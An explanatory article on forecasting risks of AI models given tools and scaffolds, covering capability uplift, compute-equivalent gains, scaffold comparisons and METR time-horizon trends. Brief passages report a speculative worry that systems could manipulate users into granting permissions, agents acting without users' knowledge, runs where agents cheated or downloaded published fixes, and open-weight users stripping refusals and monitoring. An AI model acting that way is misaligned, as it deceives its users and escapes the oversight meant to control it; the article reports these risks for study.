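# Forecasting the risks of AI systems that are given tools and work closely with people

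## What is forecast when a model is given tools and human partners

Risk forecasting for augmented AI systems means estimating in advance what harm may follow when people connect an AI model to tools, run it as an agent or work closely with it. An augmentation is anything added to a model that changes what it can bring about. Examples include a search engine, a payment system, a laboratory robot, a second model and a human partner. AI companies make these forecasts when they decide what to release and with what safeguards. Governments need them because a law takes years to write, while the systems it covers change within months. Nobody can test a combination that does not exist yet, and the person who puts it together is often not the model's developer.

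### From a model to an agent

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then train it further on selected examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The model takes in and produces text, though many current models also handle images and sound. The base system is the trained model before anyone adds tools, software or a human partner.

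Suppose the treasurer of a village hall wants to know which of three electricity tariffs will be cheapest next year. The base system can explain what a standing charge is and how to compare unit rates. But it has no access to the hall's meter readings, and any prices it gives come from its training text and may be long out of date. The treasurer still has to find the current prices and compare the tariffs.

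A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs short programs. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. The scaffold gives the model the treasurer's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a line of text naming the search tool and a query. The scaffold detects that line, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then writes a small program that applies each tariff's rates to the hall's meter readings, and the scaffold runs it and returns three totals. Finally, the model writes an email, which the scaffold passes to a mail server. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but instead of only describing tariffs, the system has found the prices, calculated the totals and emailed a recommendation to the whole committee.

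A model with a scaffold and tools that carries out a multi-step task like this one, with little human direction, is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold, which keeps the loop of reasoning, acting and observing going until the task is complete. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), makes a related distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Most people who have used "an AI" have used a system like this and never the base system on its own.

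### More done by the system, more done by people

Augmentation changes risk in two ways, and forecasters have to keep them apart because each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One risk is that the system does more by itself. The agent in the example sends an email, so a mistake in the sum reaches the committee before anyone has looked at it. How much the system can do alone depends on its permissions, the actions it has authority to take. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a system with permission to execute arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge, at which point the human is in practice no longer in the loop. To forecast this kind of risk, researchers study what agents can finish unaided and what access people are likely to grant them.

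The other is that people do more with the system. A treasurer who could never have built the spreadsheet now compares tariffs in a few minutes. Someone who wants to forge the hall's invoices can get the same help. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative, such as the internet. Researchers measure it in experiments on people called uplift studies. A model's own test scores are a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together. A person may catch the model's errors, or may believe them because the model states them fluently and confidently.

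People tend to give an agent more access when they find it helpful, so an agent that works well with people also gains autonomy. Stix and colleagues add a more speculative worry that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting tools and permissions they would otherwise have withheld.

### Why a test of the base system can mislead

The idea that a model's abilities depend on what surrounds it entered government discussion early. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper published that October, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, explained it to ministers and officials without assuming prior knowledge. The paper used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. It explained that such a model, without augmentation, responds to a request with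 a snippet of text. A scaffold prompts the model to make a plan and gives it tools, such as a web browser, to carry the plan out. AutoGPT was the best-known agent at the time, and the paper described agents as weak because they got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps.

Its next section was headed "Frontier AI could be more capable than evaluations indicate". Users kept finding abilities that testing before release had missed, and the paper listed five ways later work could add more abilities: better prompts, better tools, better scaffolds, new data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), and teamwork between AI systems. Unlike the main training run, none of these needs much computing power, so a wide range of people with access to a trained model could improve it after the developer had finished testing.

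The paper's evidence was thin. It argued more from examples than from measurements, and it carried a disclaimer that it did not represent government policy. But its warning has held up well. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, records that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they completed them over 40% of the time, and agents have improved further since. The institute also found that refining one leading model's scaffold raised its score on cyber tasks, and concluded that ordinary tests may understate what models can do.

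*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are open to a system, including tools. It then distinguishes three sets of capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include contextual capabilities and whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In the paper's example, adding two six-digit numbers is outside a model's contextual capabilities, but if the model has a web browser, it can navigate to an online calculator, which makes addition a reachable capability.

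A test of the base system measures contextual capabilities in one rather bare context, but the forecaster wants to know about a richer one. Even the reachable set may be too small, because it covers only what the system could obtain from its current context, while the UK paper was concerned with what other people might add. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that any decision to expand a system's affordances should itself undergo an audit.

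Tests can also overstate what a system will do in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems perform impressively under controlled conditions and worse in ordinary use. For instance, a pop-up advertisement on a website has been enough to derail an agent's whole task. Scores also vary with the computing power available at the time of use, since many current models improve when they can generate more intermediate steps before answering. A base system's score is therefore neither a reliable lower bound nor a reliable upper bound. Testing the base system is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and gives a common starting point for comparing models, but it measures less than a risk forecast has to cover.

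### Capability, likelihood, severity, risk

People use these words almost interchangeably in casual talk, which causes a good deal of confusion. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. By this definition, "the model can compare tariffs" is incomplete without stating which tools the model has and how often it gets the answer right.

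Likelihood is the probability that a given harm occurs within a stated period. Severity is the size of the harm if it does occur; Stix and colleagues break it down into how many people an event affects and to what degree. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. In an invented example, a 2% chance in a year that a wrong comparison costs the hall £300 gives an expected loss of £6. If the agent can also make payments, a one in 10,000 chance that it sends the hall's £60,000 of savings to a fraudster also gives an expected loss of £6. A treasurer would not regard these as the same risk, which is why forecasters usually report probability and severity separately before multiplying them.

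A highly capable system can pose little risk, and a less capable one can pose a great deal. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that risk is not intrinsic to an AI system but arises from using it for a specific question or decision. Its assessment of risk considers how much weight the output carries beside other evidence and what follows if the output is wrong. The second factor covers the severity and probability of an error, as well as its detectability, the chance of noticing it before it does damage. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transcribes archival documents for an army with one that works in the army's targeting system. Both operate in the same environment, but only the use in targeting is high-stakes.

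### Evaluations, forecasts and scenarios

An evaluation systematically assesses an existing system. For example, the treasurer could run the tariff agent on fifty old sets of bills and count the wrong answers. A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability and a date, such as a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 the hall has overpaid by more than £100 because of an error in the agent's comparison. The forecast can later be checked against what happened, and checking many such forecasts shows whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. A scenario describes a possible course of events in some detail without giving it a probability. For example, a scenario might describe what the committee would do if suppliers began to change prices every hour and dealt only with agents.

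Published work does not always distinguish forecasts from trends and scenarios, but some of it does. The AI Security Institute writes that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", although readers could easily extend the report's many rising curves. Bengio and colleagues present forecasts from expert panels alongside four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. They describe all four scenarios as plausible and do not rank them.

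Forecasting from evaluations always requires assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and defend these assumptions, both when they evaluate existing models and when they forecast future ones. The listed assumptions include that the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks adequately represent the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

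### What the forecaster must write down first

A forecaster has to name a use and specify the system before estimating anything. A question such as "how dangerous will AI agents be in two years?" has no answer because it leaves open nearly everything that determines the danger. Nine entries cover most of what matters, and the right-hand column shows them filled in for the village hall.

| Entry | What to state | Village hall example |
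|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model and version, or what level of ability for a future one | One named commercial model, reached over the internet |
| Tools | Every outside function it can call | Web search, code interpreter, email |
| Permissions | What it may do with each tool | Read meter readings, send email to committee members only |
| Computing budget | How much computation or money each task may use | £1 per comparison |
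| Number of agents | How many run, and whether they interact | One |
| Skill of the user | What the human partner can do and check | Treasurer who can read a bill but not a program |
| Safeguards | What blocks, monitors or reverses actions | Treasurer approves each email before it goes out |
| Who can add augmentations | Who could connect more tools or change the scaffold | The treasurer and the software supplier |
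| Date | The period the forecast covers | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |

A forecast should list tools and permissions separately. Stix and colleagues use the example of a system that can access a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish them. A system with permission to publish but no access to the site would be equally harmless until someone gave it access.

Once the table is filled in, a person could sensibly estimate the probability of overpaying by £100. If the agent is also allowed to sign contracts, the main worry changes from a misleading email to a binding agreement that nobody has read, and errors become harder to detect in time. If the user is an accountant who checks the program, an undetected mistake becomes less likely, even though the agent's capability is unchanged. If there are 10,000 agents instead of one, each using the same model for a different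 hall, a single flaw could lead thousands of committees to the same bad tariff at once. Testing an agent on one hall's bills provides little information about this kind of correlated failure.

The entry on who can add augmentations is easy to overlook, but it can make the other entries wrong. When a model stays on the developer's own computers, the developer keeps some control over its safeguards. The AI Security Institute notes that users of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can cheaply remove trained-in refusals and switch off monitoring, and that the developer cannot repair the copies afterwards. For such a model, the safeguards entry has to describe what the least careful user will leave in place.

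Forecasters often do not know which specification will come true, so they must estimate both the probability of each specification and the probability of harm given that specification. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the treasurer keeps the approval step all year, with a 1% chance of costly error, and a 30% chance that approval lapses, with a 5% chance of error. The overall probability of error is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.2%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the less likely case. Real forecasts also change with the conditions assumed. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters, gave an 8% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

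A narrow specification gives a question that evidence can answer, but it covers only a small part of what people will build. Nine entries with only three options each yield 19,683 different systems, and no one can forecast them all. Forecasters have to pick a few configurations that look either likely or especially harmful, and say why they picked them.

### The order of the work

After writing the specification, forecasters measure how much tools and scaffolds add to the base system, which shows what it can do now. They then project the trend in agents' capabilities to the date in the last row. Researchers also measure what people gain from working with AI and look for harms that come from delegation and dependence. Forecasters use these findings to estimate the probability of harm, or to write scenarios where the evidence doesn't support a number. Companies and governments use the results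 to set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which further protection becomes compulsory, and safety buffers that leave room for error. Finally, forecasters compare old forecasts with what happened, which requires a record from the start of exactly which system each forecast was about.

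## Measuring how much tools and scaffolds add to a model

Researchers measure what an augmentation adds by comparing a model's scores with and without it. For the village hall's tariff agent, they could run one model on the same fifty sets of bills with and without a code interpreter. In practice the comparison is difficult. A ten-point gain on a maths test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. The score also depends on how much work the testers put into the scaffold. And some tasks are impossible without tools, so there is no baseline for comparison.

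### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for measuring post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run. It measures each enhancement by how much more computing power ("compute") the developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. Training compute is a reasonable unit because more of it improves performance on most tasks in a fairly regular way. The calculation has four steps.

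1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as using five times as much training compute would have. The model doesn't necessarily improve by the same amount on other tasks, because extra training tends to help with nearly everything, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic.

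Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. Four of them also appear in the UK government's list from the same year: tools, prompting (such as asking the model to reason step by step), scaffolding and data for fine-tuning. The fifth, solution choice, means generating many answers and picking one. The paper estimates a gain and two costs for each example, as in these three cases.

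| Enhancement | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Fine-tuning teaches a model to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verification (solution choice) | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
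| LATS (scaffolding) | An agent searches through many possible actions, tests them and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper puts the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000, which many organisations that could not have trained the model can afford. These costs support the point, made by both the UK government and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), that many people could improve a model after its release.

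Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from process-based verification, in which people mark each step of a solution's reasoning and a verifier learns from those marks. An ordinary verifier learns from whether the final answer is correct, so it also learns to approve bad reasoning that reached the right number by luck. Process-based verification raised the score on a maths test by about 8 percentage points. To convert the points into compute, they compared two models that used the ordinary verifier. The smaller model scored 52%, and the larger one, with roughly 200 times more training compute, scored 72%. They assumed a log-linear relationship, in which every multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. If 20 points require a factor of 200, one point requires 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, and 8 points require 200^(8/20), so the compute-equivalent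 gain is about 8.

### Why the estimates can be too low or absurdly high

Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to work from published scores. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had about 20 times more training compute. A model without tools would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to match it on those tests, but how much more is unknown. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

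Other estimates are far too high. Minerva was a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, and answered each question by majority vote among many attempts. On a test of hard maths problems, the log-linear method gave it a gain of 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these values implausible. The method inflates gains when the line's slope is shallow. If 200 times more compute had added only 2 points in the verification example, instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as 200^4, a gain of 1.6 billion. A very large gain may only mean that extra training does little for that particular test.

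The estimated gain also depends on which models are compared. The estimate for step-by-step prompting came from a model family whose largest model had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When the team repeated the calculation with newer models, they found a much smaller gain. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their own method does well.

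The measure is often undefined for agents. A model without tools can't browse the web no matter how long it is trained, so no value of *C′* exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents with one another instead, and most later work on scaffolds has done so.

Researchers still use the unit for other purposes. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, applied it to the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on hard science questions. Across several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10, and part of the gain came from the longer reasoning at the time of use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*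 (2025) replaces the single number with a function *f(C)*, so that a better training method needs only *C/f(C)* compute to match the old method at *C*. The function allows the gain to change with the amount of compute, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published an experiment in March 2024 that measured these gains directly. It studied elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. METR ran a series of agents, each with more elicitation than the last, on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering research questions.

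The weakest agent, which combined a simple scaffold with the raw version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The same scaffold reached 30% (±6 points) with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks (±6 points), which was not a statistically significant difference from 30%.

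OpenAI's own work had therefore added about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while considerable effort by capable outsiders added little that METR could detect. METR tentatively concluded that nobody could easily make a model much more dangerous once its developer had competently trained it to act as an agent. This was somewhat reassuring about what outsiders might add after release, but the study had limits. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, left many obvious techniques untried, and used tasks that did not focus on dangerous abilities. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the measured jump from 5% to 30% may overstate the real gain.

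The experiment also illustrates under-elicitation, which happens when a test greatly underestimates what a model can do. AutoGPT and another popular open-source scaffold did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had used only AutoGPT would have underestimated what any competent programmer could get GPT-4 to do. In a risk forecast, this kind of error makes the system look safer than it is.

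Both of these studies are now dated. Toolformer had to teach a model to call a calculator, whereas developers now train their models to use tools before release. Much of what Davidson and colleagues counted as an enhancement has become part of the model, and it is unclear how much the choice of scaffold still adds.

### Comparisons of scaffolds since 2024

The AI Security Institute used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, to compare the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the best complete agent available at the time. The minimal scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, and the institute isn't sure why. Scaffolds may matter less now, but the test may also have become too easy, or scaffold builders may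 need time to catch up with new models.

In February 2026 METR published a test of whether its general-purpose scaffolds led it to underestimate some models, as critics had asked. People normally use these models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR measured the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, and compared scaffolds by recalculating the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, a METR scaffold that rates several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, barely changed its result.

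Some practitioners find this hard to reconcile with their experience. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Both observations could be correct. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, while its tests run with no human present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help although there was no user to respond.

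In a case from December 2025, by contrast, changing the scaffold nearly doubled a model's score. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its developers had run every model in the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair, and Opus 4.5 scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them the model did far better in Claude Code, and they confirmed a score of 78%. That score rose to 95% after they corrected grading errors and removed one impossible task. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

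In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a larger controlled comparison on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds: ReAct, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater design. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study, while GPT-5.5's was 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in how the software handled Anthropic's replies. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a different browsing tool and no text editor, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as scaffold design. All the models ran with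 their reasoning mode off, which is not how most people would use them.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ widely in token use and in how they fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. But with the Qwen model, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens for each task it solved, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenCode more often ran out of time, and OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions. For a forecaster, these differences matter as much as the success rate, because a cheaper scaffold allows many more attempts for the same money, and people working with a system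 that makes plausible errors need to check its work more carefully.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is chance. Agents rarely act the same way twice, and most published comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software problems, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, the same as rerunning with the original scaffold. Switching the model changed 26%. They calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one of 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. The 8-point spread that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks could easily be noise, as they acknowledge. Chance is much less likely to explain the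 36 points on CORE-Bench.

The comparisons also start from different baselines. The AI Security Institute compared a minimal scaffold with the best that anyone had built, which measures the full range of improvement. METR compared two competent scaffolds, and by 2026 a simple loop was already competent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports leaderboard scores for GPT-5 of 33.9% in a minimal scaffold and 49.6% in Codex on another set of command-line tasks. METR found no such advantage for Codex, but it used different tasks and compared Codex with a stronger scaffold. The leaderboard entries also come from different teams with different settings.

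Grading and technical connections can produce large score gaps unrelated to ability. On CORE-Bench, correcting the test accounted for 17 of the 53 points between the first score and the last. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a complete one. They also found a real loss with one Qwen model, where OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended this way, and all but one failed.

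Developers can also train a model inside their own scaffold, and it may come to depend on that scaffold's tools and conventions. The CORE-Bench team suspects that this explains the success of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, though it thinks CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may also have become a hindrance. Liu and Han cite more direct evidence. Models fine-tuned on records of runs in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less between scaffolds.

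### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

If scaffolds add less to stronger models, forecasters could worry less about future scaffolds. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for this pattern and found support for it in software repair. On a public leaderboard, the OpenHands scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own experiments, OpenCode's lead over the minimal scaffold shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

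They found the opposite when agents had to write whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models gained consistently from the elaborate scaffold, and the strongest Qwen model rose from 42.9% to 51.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that repair jobs follow a fixed routine of small edits, which recent models may have learned in training. A long, open-ended job leaves more for a scaffold to organise, but the model has to be good enough to use the scaffold.

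Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found similarly mixed results across ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 realistic work tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But those averages include credit for partly finished work. The share of tasks finished completely still varied across scaffolds by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. They ran each combination only once, so some of this variation is noise.

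Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the leading models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier GAIA questions the three Claude models fitted this prediction, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with no steady decline. The CORE-Bench results also count against the prediction, because the newer Opus gained 36 points from a scaffold that had lowered the older one's score.

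The evidence fits the narrower claim that, on a fixed set of tasks, scaffolds matter less as models come to solve most of those tasks without help. Scaffolds can still make a large difference on tasks that a model can barely do, and risk forecasts are mostly about such tasks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match, without a scaffold, what another model did with one. Models of the same size fell short, while larger ones could narrow or close the gap. A bigger model may therefore no longer need today's scaffolds, but people will build new ones around it. In the AI Security Institute's data, the newest model in a minimal scaffold had never matched the best agent of the previous generation.

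Older models can also keep improving. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. On one platform, its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points with scaffolds it wrote itself and by 31 with scaffolds written by stronger models. If this holds more widely, a model with public weights will become more capable each time a model appears that can write better scaffolds for it.

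### A procedure for a fair measurement

These studies suggest how to measure what a scaffold or tool adds.

1. Specify the system as for a forecast, and add the exact version of the scaffold.
2. Choose tasks that nobody used to train the model or tune the scaffold, and enough of them to detect a difference of the size that matters.
3. Test a minimal scaffold, the developer's own and the best one from outside, and spend similar effort on tuning each, using separate practice tasks.
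4. Change one thing at a time. To measure a tool, keep the scaffold fixed, and to measure a scaffold, keep the tools fixed.
5. Run each combination at least twice with nothing changed, and compare the gap between scaffolds with the gap between runs.
6. Raise the budget until the score stops rising.
7. Read the records of failed attempts and of suspicious successes, and correct faults in the grading or the connections.
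8. Report every combination, with the cost of each solved task.

Suppose the treasurer's software supplier offers a new scaffold for the tariff agent. On the fifty old sets of bills, the current scaffold gets 41 right and the new one gets 45. Before paying for the new one, the treasurer runs the current one again, and it gets 44. The new scaffold beats that second run by only one set, and fifty sets are too few to tell whether it is better.

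The third step needs both the simple scaffold and the elaborate ones because extra components can lower a model's score. When Hu and colleagues added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold, helper agents designed for the task raised one model's score by 5.9 points, while a component that shortened the agent's record of its own work lowered it by 4.9. The practice tasks matter because a scaffold picked for its score on the final test tends to look better than it is. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and then tested it on others. The share of work finished completely was less than 3 points higher than when they used one scaffold for every model.

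A score reported without its scaffold is a clear sign of a poor measurement. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better, so a reader who knows only the model can't interpret its score. A high score from an agent with open web access is also suspect. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the internet in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs.

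Uneven effort is harder to spot, because reports seldom state how long the testers worked on each model. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds, which is sensible for a single model. But if a line is drawn through many such figures, part of its slope may come from changes in the testers' effort and not from the models.

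## Projecting what agents will be able to do

Most risk forecasts concern agents a year or more away, so forecasters extend the trend in past measurements to the date the forecast specifies. They most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon is easier to compare with a job someone might delegate than a 62% score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

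### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, slightly less than the ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task.

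The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. For an agent with a horizon of 5 hours and a β of 0.7, the predicted chance of success is about 80% on 75-minute tasks and about 20% on 20-hour tasks.

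The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over 2 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

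### From a trend to a forecast

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the projection takes one line:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In this formula, h₀ is the current horizon, t is the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 7 months gives 5 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, a year later. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 5 × 2^(12/4.3), or about 35 hours.

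Both doubling times come from METR, and they differ mainly in the year the trend starts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the horizons on a larger set of tasks. It gives the three doubling times below, and the other columns show the formula's results for each.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon 12 months after 5 hours | Months from 5 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
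|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | About 18 hours | 33 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | About 35 hours | 22 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | About 87 hours | 15 |

METR rounds the first figure up to 7 months, although it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the older set of 170 tasks and 131 days on the new set of 228. The models were mostly the same, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

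There is also some reason to distrust the faster rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve that let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The recent trend thus includes progress through the easier range, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

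METR has used the trend in risk assessments. In November 2025 it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Because this was in line with earlier models, and nothing else about the model looked likely to change the risk, METR treated the model as a low-risk incremental improvement.

A public forecast from January 2026 shows that such projections can be too low. The researcher Ajeya Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the figure to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra had abandoned this forecast by early March, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about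 12 hours and could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if the horizon could be measured at all.

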